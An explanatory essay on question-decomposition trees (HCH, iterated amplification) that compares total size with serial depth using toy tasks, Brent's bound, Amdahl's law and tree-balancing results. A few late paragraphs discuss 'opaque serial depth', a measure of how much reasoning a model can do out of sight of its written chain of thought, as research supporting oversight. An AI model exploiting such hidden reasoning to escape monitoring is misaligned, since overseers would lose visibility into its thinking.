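# Serial depth and total size of question-decomposition trees

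## Answering a question by splitting it into smaller ones

Question decomposition is a way of answering a question that is too hard to answer in one go. Someone splits the question into smaller ones, collects an answer to each, and combines the answers. If a smaller question is still too hard, they split it again. Committees and research groups have long worked roughly this way. Around 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, began turning it into a method for training AI systems on tasks that no person can perform or judge unaided. More recently, several groups have built language models that hand parts of a task to fresh copies of themselves.

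A good everyday example is a city choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use it because the usual ways of training a model fit it badly. A model that imitates human judgements inherits their faults, and a model that learns from how transit systems actually turn out has to wait ten years for each new data point. So they split the comparison. Which design is more useful? Which costs more in total? What could go wrong with each? The cost question then splits like this:

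- Compare the non-financial costs.
  - What happens to the landscape and to space in the city?
  - How much disruption will construction and maintenance cause?
  - What are the social consequences?
- Compare the construction costs.
  - What did comparable projects cost?
  - How does this project differ from them?
- Compare the maintenance costs over time.
  - What kinds of maintenance cost are there, and how large is each?
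  - What do comparable projects show?
- Decide how to weigh costs now against costs later.
  - What interest would the city pay on its debt?
  - What else could the money earn?
  - How much do we care about the present over the future?

A question-decomposition tree is the whole structure, from the question at the top down to the questions that someone can answer directly. A call is one run of the answerer, which can be a person or a model, on one question. The call includes combining any subanswers, which in the transit case means deciding what a shorter wait is worth and which risks the city should accept. The full sketch has 28 questions on four levels and ends with an ellipsis.

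Some of these calls are independent. The call that looks up interest rates need not wait for the one that estimates the disruption from construction. But a call can't work out how this project differs from comparable ones until another call has found them, and the call that combines the cost figures has to finish after all the calls that produce them. A tree can therefore be measured by its total number of calls and, separately, by the length of its longest sequence of calls in which each waits for the one before.

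### Humans Consulting HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018; first posted in January 2016) extends this idea to unlimited depth. Suppose Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can then consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment".

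The definition doesn't guarantee that the consulting stops. The commenter Vaniver pointed out under the post that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, there is an infinite tower of Hughs and nobody does any work. The tower ends if Hugh answers what he can and splits only what he can't. In Vaniver's example, Hugh sees that he could prove a mathematical conjecture given lemmas A, B and C, and asks for each. The copy working on A asks for three lemmas of its own. The copy working on the first of those proves it without further help, and the proofs are passed back up. Copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times. If the questions run in circles, HCH has no unique answer. Christiano conceded this, and said that someone would then have to rule out the bad solutions.

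Another commenter, cousin_it, asked what a finite version could do with ten levels of people, each with one day to think and ten questions to put to the level below. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass along pointers, meaning references to material they need not read themselves. He added that most people were less optimistic. That tree contains 1,111,111,111 people and about three million years of thinking. Yet if everybody asks all ten questions at once, the longest chain of people waiting on one another is only ten people, one per level.

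In HCH, Hugh's clock stops when he asks a question and restarts when the answer arrives. Ought, a non-profit that studied how people can divide up thinking, gives each person 15 minutes in its review *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. If the clock kept running, the whole tree would have to finish within the top person's 15 minutes, which would defeat the purpose of asking. Real people can't be paused while they wait, so Ought preferred a relay, in which one worker works until they ask the first subquestion and another continues from written notes once the answer arrives.

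The same review compares HCH with a simpler scheme, iteration, in which people work on the whole question one after another, each starting from the previous person's notes. HCH branches and has no limit on the number of calls. Iteration with a budget of n calls is a single chain of n calls, so extra workers can't speed it up.

In strong HCH, Hugh can send follow-up messages to a copy he has already consulted, and his messages can contain pointers to other copies. In weak HCH, each copy receives one question, returns one answer and cannot be consulted again.

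### Iterated amplification

Nobody can run HCH, but iterated amplification is a training method meant to produce the same answers without ever running more than one level of the tree.

Christiano (2019), in *Capability amplification*, gives a toy example. A weak model cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Amplification is answering questions this way, with a person consulting several copies of the current model. Distillation then trains the model to give directly the answer that the person and the copies reached together.

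Write H for the person and X for the model. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, four things happen side by side, over and over:

1. H takes a question, puts a subquestion to X, reads the reply, puts another, and after a fixed number of these writes a final answer.
2. A helper model, H′, learns from the records of these sessions to imitate H's part, which is choosing subquestions and combining replies.
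3. H′ takes H's place and, with X's help, answers many more questions than a person would have time for.
4. X trains on those questions and answers until it can produce the answers without asking anything.

At the start X answers at random, so H has to work unaided and gets only the easy questions right. X learns to answer those. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can handle, X learns to answer the slightly harder questions, and the process repeats with still harder ones. *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post in Christiano's series on the method, compares this with the Go program AlphaGo Zero, in which a neural network suggests moves, a search procedure calls the network many times to find a better move, and the network then learns to predict what the search chose.

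If each amplified answer uses k calls to X and X learns perfectly in every round, then X stands in for one person after one round, a person with k helpers after two, and a tree of 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people after n. With k = 10, ten rounds cover the billion-person tree that cousin_it described, though each amplified answer takes only one H and ten calls to X. The trained X is an ordinary model that doesn't keep the tree, and it may solve the problem quite differently from H.

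Learning is imperfect in practice, and accuracy falls as the number of levels grows. X is always a little less accurate than the amplified system it imitates, and that system needs several correct answers from X at the level below. Christiano and colleagues saw both effects in their training curves.

### Which costs count in training

Running the full trees would be infeasible even for toy problems. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) tested five such problems, including finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, and describes the effort of assembling the solutions by hand as exponential. Amplification learned all five, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 example decompositions per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. A hand-written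 program stood in for H, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions.

Generating the training answers roughly doubled the computing needed. Each answer took 3 to 10 calls each to X and H′, but X then trained on it about ten times, so generating the data took about as much computing as training on it. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the imaginary tree.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei claim that the requirements on decomposition are looser in two further ways. The decomposition can be inefficient, because if ten copies of X together do 10% better than one copy, that is still a signal to train on. The copies can also run one after another instead of in parallel. The three note that many tasks may be inherently hard to parallelise, which is a problem for a team of people, but say that it does no harm here.

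In the discussion under Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, one commenter objected that creative and engineering work often depends on a wide body of half-digested knowledge, and that branches of a search need to learn from one another as they go. The commenter argued that a tree in which messages travel only up and down would waste enormous effort imitating this. Christiano agreed about the waste but argued that it didn't matter. He said one branch can get another's findings by rerunning that whole branch inside itself. This takes no extra computation in training, because only a fixed number of calls exist at any time and the network has learned to do the rest. An inefficient tree mainly changes how many rounds of amplification the training needs, and he expected the pace to depend mostly on how fast the underlying model can learn new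 things.

In the same exchange, he called even a tenfold slowdown of the whole scheme "almost totally doomed", presumably because less careful developers would get there first. He accepted heavy computation only in the imaginary tree, not on a real computer. Similarly, in the guest post, the finished model should need no more compute to run than any other of its kind, but the amount of compute needed to train it is an open question.

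I think Christiano's reply is right that each round takes about the same amount of computation, whatever the size of the tree behind it. But it assumes that X can learn what the amplified system does in every round. In *Capability amplification*, Christiano gives the amplified system a whole day to improve on a model that answers in one second, and lets it use that day as wastefully as anyone likes. However, every model along the way has to belong to a class that we can run efficiently, such as whatever a ten-layer neural network can implement. A network of that kind would therefore have to be able to reproduce the amplified system's answers in every round.

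A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output, through a fixed number of layers. It can do a vast amount of work in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, using one forward pass for each token (a word or a piece of one). A standard language model therefore has to write out any sufficiently long sequential reasoning, and *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this consequence.

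One of the five toy tasks shows that a trained network can nevertheless avoid a long chain of steps. The model sees a shuffle of up to 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions. H halves the number of repetitions, finds where the item lands after the first half, then asks the same question again from there. These questions nest only five levels deep, but the later half always waits for the earlier one, so running the tree literally for 63 repetitions takes 63 lookups in a row. The network that learned the task had six layers to read the shuffle and three to answer, so it can't have made the lookups one per layer and must have found a shorter way.

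The computation and time required change again when somebody runs the tree itself instead of training on it. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study a language model that can call itself on a subtask and gets back only the answer. In their basic design the caller pauses while the subtask runs, so the calls happen one at a time and the user waits for all of them. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) reports that the first split a model chooses matters a good deal for its final result, even though models often recover from a bad one. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), a model trained to delegate beat its untrained base by 12.4 points on average. Its top-level call used a third of the turns and a sixth of the input tokens, but these figures exclude the turns and tokens used by the calls below it.

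Total tree size therefore adds little computation in amplification with successful distillation, but a lot in the other setting. The effect of the longest dependent chain is less clear. Training removed the chain in the shuffling task, but a model that has to write out its reasoning must work through every step in sequence. This leaves open whether a longer chain still adds computation when a larger tree does not, and for which questions.

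## Total size, nesting depth and the longest dependent chain

The cost comparison in the transit example takes 15 calls: the question itself, its four subquestions and the ten questions below those. Most of these calls can run at the same time. The longest dependent chain runs through the construction branch: find comparable projects, say how this project differs, work out the construction costs, and combine all the costs. So at least four calls have to run one after another, however many people are available.

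Four numbers describe a tree like this:

- Total size (W) is the number of calls in the fully unfolded tree. A question that comes up five times counts five times.
- Distinct questions (Q) is the number of calls left when people answer each different question once and reuse the answer.
- Nesting depth (D) is the number of levels of subquestions below the top question.
- Serial depth (S) is the number of calls in the longest chain in which each call needs the result of the one before.

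Computer scientists in parallel computing call total size the work and serial depth the span, hence the letters W and S. In the cost comparison, W is 15, D is 2 and S is 4. Q is also 15, or 14 if the construction and maintenance branches share a single search for comparable projects.

Parallelism is W divided by S, here 3.75. It is the average number of workers busy if the work finishes as early as possible.

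One rule settles the counting. Every call costs one unit, which pays for combining the subanswers, or for answering directly if the call asks nothing. The combining has to wait for the subanswers it uses. Asking a question is free. For a call that asks nothing, W and S are 1 and D is 0. For any other call:

- W = 1 + the sum of W over its subquestions
- D = 1 + the largest D among its subquestions
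- S = 1 + the time at which the last subanswer arrives

A subanswer arrives S units after its subquestion can be asked, where S is the value for the subquestion's own subtree. A subquestion that uses no earlier answer can be asked at time 0. Otherwise it must wait for the last answer it uses. When no question in the tree uses an earlier answer, S is D + 1. When every question needs the answer before it, all the calls form one chain and S equals W. For other trees, S falls between D + 1 and W.

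### Two trees with 63 calls

Two of the toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used show how much nesting depth and serial depth can differ. In one, the shuffling task, σ(x) is the position of item x after one shuffle σ, and σ³²(x) is its position after 32. The caller halves the number of repetitions by using σ³²(x) = σ¹⁶(σ¹⁶(x)).

The other task starts from a table f that assigns −1, 0 or 1 to every string of six binary digits. The question is what f sums to over all strings that match a pattern such as `0*****`, where each star can be 0 or 1. The caller asks for the sum with the first star set to 0, then with it set to 1, and adds the two.

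The trees for 32 repetitions and for five stars have the same shape. Each has one call at the top, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 calls at the next four levels, and finally 32 calls that each look up a single value.

| | Shuffle, 32 repetitions | Sum, five stars |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that split their question | 31 | 31 |
| Calls that look up a value | 32 | 32 |
| Total size W | 63 | 63 |
| Nesting depth D | 5 | 5 |
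| Serial depth S | 63 | 6 |
| Parallelism W/S | 1 | 10.5 |

The smallest piece of each tree explains the difference. To find where x lands after two shuffles, the caller looks up where x goes, gets y, and then looks up where y goes. The second lookup needs the result of the first, so the two lookups and the combining step form a chain of three. To sum over one star, the caller can look up both values at once and then add them, which makes a chain of two.

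At every level of the shuffle, the later half can't start until the earlier half has finished, so S(2k) = 2S(k) + 1. Starting from S(1) = 1, this gives 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. At every level of the sum, the halves run in parallel, so S(2k) = S(k) + 1, which gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. With 20 doublings instead of five, both trees have 2,097,151 calls on 21 levels, but the serial depth is 2,097,151 for the shuffle and 21 for the sum.

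The contrast between the tasks holds whichever counting rule is used, though the exact figures change. Christiano and colleagues let the answerer do lookups without counting them, which gives a serial depth of 31 for the shuffle and 5 for the sum. If the shuffle's combining steps are left out instead, since the caller only passes the last answer back, its chain is 32 lookups. A stricter rule would count every turn in Ought's relay, where a new worker takes over whenever answers come back. Each splitting call in the shuffle then takes three turns, and the whole tree takes 125 turns in a row. Each splitting call in the sum takes two turns, because the caller asks both questions at once, and the longest chain is 11 of the tree's 94 turns.

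Serial depth depends on whether the caller could have written the later question before seeing the earlier answer, which you can't determine from a log of who asked what and when. In the experiments, H put its subquestions to X one at a time in both tasks, so the records of the sum look as sequential as those of the shuffle. Serial depth also depends on how the question is split, and a different tree can give σ³²(x) with a much shorter chain.

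### Repeated questions

Total size can also mislead when the same question comes up many times. A third task from Christiano and colleagues gives the model an 8-by-8 table for a function f and a list of up to 64 definitions. Each definition sets a variable either to a number, as in x := 3, or to f(y, z), where y and z come earlier in the list. To find x, the caller looks up its definition, asks for the values of y and z, and then looks up f(y, z) in the table.

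Suppose the list sets x(1) to a number and every later variable to x(i) = f(x(i−1), x(i−1)). Each later variable uses the previous one twice, so the unfolded tree for x(n) has 2ⁿ − 1 calls. For n = 64 that is about 18 billion billion calls, but only 64 distinct questions, and one worker who writes down the answers can finish in 64 steps. W/S is about 290 million billion, but with reuse the tree is a single chain and a second worker has nothing to do. If workers can share answers, Q/S is the better measure of how many of them the tree can occupy.

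The lists in the experiments produced much smaller trees. Christiano and colleagues set the first √N variables (eight for N = 64) to random numbers and defined each later variable from a random pair of earlier ones. From the ninth variable on, the average size of the unfolded tree is 1 plus twice the average size for all earlier variables, which gives 4i/9 − 1 calls for variable i, or about 27 for the last one.

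The number of distinct questions can be estimated from a random graph built in almost the same way. *The number of descendants in a random directed acyclic graph* (Janson, 2023) studies a graph that starts from one point and links each new point to two earlier ones chosen at random. In a graph of n points, the average number that the last one depends on, directly or indirectly, grows as about 2.09√n. The formula works well even for small graphs. For n = 100 and two starting points, the exact average is 20.79 and the formula gives 20.88. For n = 64 it gives about 17. The eight fixed numbers in the actual task can only lower this, because a variable with a fixed value leads to no further questions. Reuse therefore saves at least ten of the 27 calls on average.

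The saving grows quickly with the length of the list. If only the first variable has a fixed value, the unfolded tree for the last of n variables has 2n − 1 calls on average. With a million variables, that is about two million calls but only about 2,090 distinct questions. Devroye and Janson (2009), in *Long and short paths in uniform random recursive dags*, point out that the longest path in such a graph sets the time to compute a value. For the last variable, that path is at most about 4.31 times the natural logarithm of n, or about 60 steps for a million variables. Dividing the 2,090 distinct questions by 60 steps gives room for about 35 workers, while the same calculation with the unfolded tree's two million calls gives over 30,000.

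Reuse can also shorten the chain. Suppose the shuffle just swaps x and y. After 16 shuffles x is back where it started, so the second half of the question is the same as the first and its answer is already known. This leaves seven distinct questions, which form a single chain. If x is in a loop of at least 32 items, all 63 questions are different. In a random shuffle of 64 items, x is in such a loop slightly more than half the time.

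Ought suggests storing past replies and checking them before making a new call. This saves more work if some details are hidden from the caller, because a reply that didn't use those details is valid whatever they are. In the shuffle, the caller who splits 32 repetitions into 16 and 16 doesn't need to know which item x is, so the 31 splitting calls reduce to five distinct decisions, one per level. The 32 lookups still run one after another, because each requires knowing its item.

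### How much extra workers help

Lecture notes from NYU give two lower limits on the time T that p workers need to finish a job. T can't be less than S, the length of the longest dependent chain, because the calls in that chain must run one after another. T also can't be less than W/p, where W is the total number of calls, because p workers complete at most p calls per step. The same notes recommend greedy scheduling, in which no worker sits idle while a call is ready to run.

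The upper limit goes back to 1974, when Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved that

T ≤ (W − S)/p + S.

The proof starts with unlimited workers, in which case the job takes S steps. Let sᵢ be the number of calls that run in step i. With only p workers, step i takes sᵢ/p steps rounded up, which is at most (sᵢ + p − 1)/p. Adding this up over all S steps gives W/p + S(p − 1)/p, which equals the bound. Brent assumed that every operation takes one unit of time and ignored the time for fetching data, storing results and communicating. That is a generous assumption for people or language models that have to read long notes before they start.

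For the two trees with 63 calls, the bound and the best possible schedules look like this:

| Workers | Shuffle, steps | Sum, steps | Brent's bound for the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | 63 | 32 | 34.5 |
| 8 | 63 | 10 | 13.1 |
| 16 | 63 | 7 | 9.6 |
| 32 | 63 | 6 | 7.8 |

Extra workers don't speed up the shuffle. For the sum, 16 workers get within one step of the minimum, but reaching it takes 32 because all 32 lookups must happen at once.

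The billion-person tree that cousin_it described has a parallelism of about 111 million. Each person has one day to think, so a thousand people working through it would need up to about 3,000 years, a million people about three years, and a billion people ten days. These figures assume that everyone asks their ten questions at once. If each question depended on the answer to the last, the work would take three million years however many people did it.

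Amdahl's law limits the speedup from parallel work according to the share s of a job that has to run in sequence. If the rest divides perfectly among p workers, the speedup is 1/(s + (1 − s)/p), which never exceeds 1/s. The limit is a factor of 20 when 95% of the job can run in parallel and a factor of 2 when 50% can.

In the sum, 6 of the 63 calls lie on the longest chain, so s is 9.5% and the ceiling on speedup is 10.5, which equals the parallelism. Substituting S/W for s turns Amdahl's formula into Brent's bound. With eight workers, both give 13.1 steps, but the real schedule takes 10. The formula assumes that the other workers are idle during the sequential part, whereas in a tree, other calls can run alongside those on the longest chain.

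A single long chain can limit the speedup of a tree that is otherwise very parallel. A question that needs both the shuffled position and the sum takes 127 calls with a serial depth of 64, so no number of workers can double the speed.

The law comes from an argument by Amdahl (1967), whose paper contains no equations. He observed that about 40% of the instructions computers executed managed data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. That limited the speedup to five to seven times.

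Gustafson (1988) objected in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that people with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem. At Sandia National Laboratories, his group ran three physics programs, with sequential shares of 0.4 to 0.8%, on 1,024 processors. Amdahl's formula would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200 on a problem of fixed size. The group got speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 by letting the problem grow with the machine.

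Gustafson's objection holds for the sum but not for the shuffle. In the sum, each extra star doubles the number of calls but adds only one step to the chain, so a larger problem can occupy more workers. In the shuffle, doubling the repetitions doubles both the number of calls and the length of the chain. A larger problem helps only if its new parts don't depend on one another.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five language-model agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, assigned to agents in advance. In the highly parallel version, 18 of the subtasks were independent. In the mixed version, 10 formed a chain, and in the highly serial version, 16 depended on one another. The speedups followed the predicted order, and extra agents gave practically no speedup on the highly serial jobs. Even on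 the highly parallel jobs, the typical speedup was 2.19, while the formula allows 3.6 for five agents. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of that gap, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's speedup was not significantly below the formula's prediction.

However, Amdahl's formula isn't a strict ceiling for jobs like the mixed one. If all the subtasks take equally long, one agent can work through the chain of ten while another does the ten independent subtasks. The two agents finish in half the time, a speedup of 2, but the formula gives only 1.33. For a team of any size, the speedup is at most W/S = 20/10 = 2.

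### When calls are not the same size

Real calls differ in length, so W and S can be measured in running time. W becomes the total running time of all calls. In a handout from the University of Washington (2022), the span is the total running time along the path that takes longest, which may not be the path with the most calls. If one of the 32 lookups in the sum takes 100 units instead of one, W rises to 162 and S to 105, so the parallelism drops from 10.5 to about 1.5, even though the dependencies between questions are unchanged.

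Brent's bound still holds after this change if the schedule is greedy. Whenever some worker is idle, every ready call is already running, so the longest remaining chain is getting shorter. The periods when some worker is idle therefore last at most S in total. At least one worker is always busy, so the idle time summed over the workers is at most (p − 1)S. Adding that to W and dividing by p gives the same formula as before.

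A harder problem is that counting calls ignores the work done inside each one. Ought gives a person 15 minutes per call. If one lookup takes 20 seconds, that person could do all 32 lookups of the shuffle in under 11 minutes without asking anybody. W and S would both be 1, yet the lookups would still happen one after another. Making calls bigger can give any tree a serial depth of 1, so the number of calls means little until the work allowed per call is fixed. If every call uses Ought's full 15 minutes, the shuffle takes 63 calls in a row, or nearly 16 hours, and the sum takes 90 minutes.

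A language model's chain of thought takes one forward pass per token, so a call that answers after 1,000 tokens of reasoning contains a chain of at least 1,000 passes. A tree with a single call can therefore have a longer chain of passes than the 63-call shuffle tree would have if each of its calls answered in one pass.

One can go further and count elementary steps inside the pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do this with circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. They chose it over counting layers because it isn't clear what a layer is. Normalisation could be a layer or part of one, and an attention layer does more than a simple linear layer. In circuit depth, one step is an operation on at most two numbers, such as an addition, and the depth is the number of steps on the longest path from input to output. Adding n numbers has a depth of about log₂ n, because one can add them in pairs,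 then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on. This is the same tree as the sum over stars. A tiny network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four units has a depth of nine.

By this measure, one pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, is at most 11,662 steps deep at its longest input. If each of the 63 calls in the shuffle took one such pass, the chain would be at most about 735,000 steps. A single call that writes 1,000 tokens could reach 11.7 million steps.

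These step counts are only upper bounds, and they depend on conventions. The minimum depth is hard to find, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the depth of one good arrangement of the arithmetic. Their program for automating the calculation gives 14,856 for the same model, 27% more than the calculation by hand. A limit on the number of operations is also necessary, because a huge lookup table would make any function shallow.

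Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, allow any operation that turns two 32-bit values into one, and at most 10²⁶ operations in total. For a standard model with L layers, width d and an input of n tokens, they estimate a depth of about L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17), with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and 131,072 tokens of input would have a depth of about 4,920 steps. They concede that their measure overstates the depth of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because it counts a long sequence of very small, unimportant computations.

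Depth per pass varies far less than the number of passes. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-source chain-of-thought model that exceeds 17,000 steps per pass, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues put Gemma 3 1B, a small model, at no more than 4,490. These figures are less than a factor of four apart, while one call can easily write a thousand times as many tokens as another. Counting the tokens that must come one after another is therefore usually enough to compare model calls.

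Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and later Sheffield and colleagues, use opaque serial depth to measure how much reasoning a model can do out of sight, so they restart the count at every written token. By that count, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of ordinary text is no deeper than one that answers after a single pass, and a team of agents that communicate in text is no deeper than one agent. To measure how long somebody has to wait, the passes have to be added together.

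### Questions that depend on an answer only sometimes

In the shuffle, the later question always needs the earlier answer, because the caller can't write it without knowing y. In other problems, the caller can choose whether to wait for an answer. Suppose a caller wants to find the one contract out of 32 that contains a certain clause. Reading the contracts one at a time and stopping at the right one takes 16.5 calls on average, each waiting for the one before. Asking about all 32 at once and combining the replies takes 33 calls with a serial depth of 2. The caller can write every question in advance, so waiting only saves calls. The problem's serial depth therefore depends on whether the caller is willing to ask unnecessary questions.

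The length of the chain can also depend on the answers. Multiplying two numbers normally requires both, but if one turns out to be zero, the other doesn't matter. Devroye and Janson consider circuits in which a value is known as soon as either of its two inputs is known. The time then depends on the shortest path instead of the longest, which is about 0.37 times the natural logarithm of the number of variables. In a graph of a million variables, the shortest path is about five steps, while the longest chain could have 60. If one input is enough only occasionally, the serial depth falls somewhere in between and varies from run to run. The worst case is the safe estimate, but the average over typical questions may be much lower.

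This rarely matters in the assignment task. Knowing y alone determines f(y, z) only if every entry in y's row of the table is the same. In a table filled at random with numbers from 1 to 8, that happens for about one row in two million.

For some decompositions, W, D and S are all infinite. In the shortest-path task of Christiano and colleagues, one of the questions is which point comes first on the path from x to y. To answer it, the caller first asks the same question again, then tries another candidate, checks whether each is next to x, and keeps the one that seems closer to the goal. Because the question repeats at every level, the fully unfolded tree never ends. Christiano and colleagues could still train on it because the model's current guess replaces everything below the first level.

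## Rebuilding a deep tree as a shallow one

The shuffle's 63 calls form a single chain, but the item can be in only 64 places. The caller can ask about all 64 in advance and, once it knows the item's position, keep the one answer that applies. This shortens the chain but adds questions, and the number added depends mostly on how many different answers the earlier question could have had.

### Asking about every possible state

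To find σ³²(x), the caller asks where each of the 64 items ends up after 16 shuffles. The reply for x gives its position, y, and the reply for y gives the position after 16 more shuffles, which is the answer. Each of the 64 helpers does the same with 8 shuffles, their helpers do it with 4, and so on down to single shuffles, which anyone can look up. The longest chain has six calls, for 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 shuffles. Each level fills in a complete table for twice as many shuffles as the level below, which is known as table doubling.

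| Method for 32 shuffles | Calls | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Follow one item | 63 | 63 |
| All 64 items, answers shared | 321 | 6 |
| All 64 items, answers not shared | 1,090,785,345 | 6 |

With sharing, there is one call for each entry in five 64-entry tables, plus one for the top question. Without it, every helper needs 64 more helpers, and the bottom level alone has 64⁵ lookups, about 1.07 billion. In iterated amplification, the trained model X replaces the shared tables. A person working this way asks X 64 questions instead of two, so each training example needs 32 times as many calls to X, regardless of how many levels are below.

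Extra workers now help, but only if there are enough of them. Five workers filling in tables need more steps than the original chain's 63. Six workers need at most 56 steps, and 64 workers need six steps.

More generally, suppose that each step passes on a state of s bits, which has 2ˢ possible values, and that every step follows the same rule. Then T steps take about 2ˢ × log₂ T distinct questions and a chain of about log₂ T calls, so the number of questions grows slowly with the number of steps. For the shuffle, where s is 6, the tables for 2²⁰ steps (about a million) take 1,281 calls with a chain of 21, while the original tree has two million calls in a row. But each extra bit of state doubles the number of questions, and a state of 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ possible values.

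The number of distinct questions also rises if the steps differ. With 32 different shuffles, a table for the first 16 can't be reused for the last 16, so the caller needs a separate table for each half, quarter and so on. That makes 3,969 distinct questions instead of 321, though the chain still has six calls.

Tables of this kind don't work when a state can lead to several others, because there is no single "position after 16 steps" to write down. The standard example is asking whether you can get from a to b in at most 64 steps in a network of one-way streets. Walter Savitch published a method for this in 1970. For every possible midpoint u, the caller asks two questions: whether you can get from a to u in at most 32 steps, and whether you can get from u to b in at most 32 steps. You can get from a to b if both answers are yes for at least one u. The caller can ask all these questions at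 once, since none of them uses the answer to another.

With 64 points, each call asks 128 questions and the chain has seven calls. There are 24,577 distinct questions if callers share answers, but without sharing there are 128⁶ calls at the bottom, about 4.4 trillion. The same recursion can return distances instead of yes or no if each call adds the distances for the two halves at every midpoint and returns the smallest sum. That gives the shortest-path task of Christiano and colleagues a finite tree, whereas the decomposition they used never ends.

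Savitch wanted to save memory, not time. One person can run all the calls in turn, remembering only the current question at each of the seven levels. This takes 4.4 trillion lookups because the person forgets every other answer and has to work it out again whenever it is needed. Savitch proved more generally that if a machine that can guess solves a problem with a certain amount of memory, an ordinary machine can solve it with the square of that amount.

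### Cutting a tree in the middle

Suppose a chain has 64 yes-or-no questions, and each needs the answer to the one before. A caller can ask one helper for the answer to question 32 while two others work out question 64, one assuming that the answer to question 32 is yes and the other assuming it is no. Once the first helper answers, the caller keeps the result based on the correct assumption. Each helper has a chain of 32 questions and can split it the same way. The longest chain of calls shrinks from 64 to 7, but the total number of calls grows to 1,093, or 247 if the helpers share answers.

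Most trees aren't plain chains, but the same cut works on lopsided trees with side branches. The logician's version concerns formulas, meaning expressions in which each intermediate result feeds into exactly one later step. Fournier, Limaye and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Depth-Reductions for Algebraic Formulas*, credit Spira (1971) and, independently, Khrapchenko with the result for yes-or-no formulas. For a tree in which every call combines two answers, it goes like this:

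1. Start at the top and keep moving into the larger branch until you reach one with at most two-thirds of the bottom-level questions. It will always have at least a third of them.
2. Ask for the answer to that branch. At the same time, ask for the answer to the whole tree with the branch replaced by "yes", and again with it replaced by "no".
3. When the branch's answer arrives, keep whichever of the other two results matches it.
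4. Cut each of the three smaller trees in the same way.

Every cut leaves trees with at most two-thirds as many bottom-level questions. A tree with a million bottom-level questions therefore needs a chain of about 35 calls, even if the original chain was hundreds of thousands of calls long. The number of bottom-level calls can grow from n to at most n². Suppose the branch holds a share b of the questions. If each smaller tree needs at most the square of its size in bottom-level calls, the three together need at most (b² + 2(1 − b)²)n², which is no more than n² when b is between a third and two-thirds.

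Reusing intermediate results greatly reduces the total size. Ganardi and Lohrey (2017), in *A universal tree balancing theorem*, describe Spira's result as a circuit, a network in which several later steps can use the same step's output. The circuit's size is proportional to n and its depth is proportional to log n.

The French textbook *Méthodes Matricielles Introduction à la Complexité Algébrique* (2016) bounds the depth of the shallowest circuit for any yes-or-no function. If the function's smallest formula has size τ, that depth is at least log₂(τ + 1) and at most about 3.4 times that. So a yes-or-no question with a small tree always has a shallow one too.

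However, this guarantee covers total size, not the number of distinct questions. In the list of definitions where each variable uses the previous one twice, 64 distinct questions unfold into a tree of 18 billion billion calls. Cutting that tree in the middle gives a chain of about 110 calls, longer than the original chain of 64. Table doubling still works there because each variable has only eight possible values. It takes 41 distinct questions and a chain of six.

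### Answers that aren't yes or no

Arithmetic trees can also be cut, even though the lower branch could return any number. Brent, Kuck and Maruyama showed how in 1973, and Brent extended their method in the 1974 paper that also contains his scheduling bound. The lower branch appears only once in the tree, and everything above it only adds and multiplies, so whatever number y the branch returns, the final answer has the form a × y + b. The caller asks one helper for y, another for a and a third for b.

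Without knowing y, the helpers can simplify 3 + 2 × (5 + 4 × (1 + 6 × y)) to 48y + 21. If y turns out to be 7, the answer is 357. The numbers 48 and 21 are enough to compute the answer for any y, so the caller doesn't have to prepare for each possible value.

Ganardi and Lohrey turn this into a general method. They call the upper part a tree with a hole, and treat it as a function from the missing answer to the final one. Any tree can be cut into such pieces without knowing what its questions mean, but this helps only if the functions have short descriptions that can be combined. For yes-or-no questions, there are only four functions: always yes, always no, the same answer and the opposite answer. For addition and multiplication, two numbers are enough to describe each function, or three if the order of multiplication matters.

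A paragraph-long answer usually has no such shortcut. If the step above can react to any detail of the paragraph, the only general description of the upper part is a list with one entry per possible paragraph. A text of 500 letters and spaces has more than 10⁷⁰⁰ possible versions. The cost is high long before that, as the figures for a chain of 64 different steps show:

| Possible answers at each step | Distinct questions | Total calls without sharing | Serial depth |
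|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 247 | 1,093 | 7 |
| 8 | 967 | 597,871 | 7 |
| 64 | 7,687 | 77 billion | 7 |
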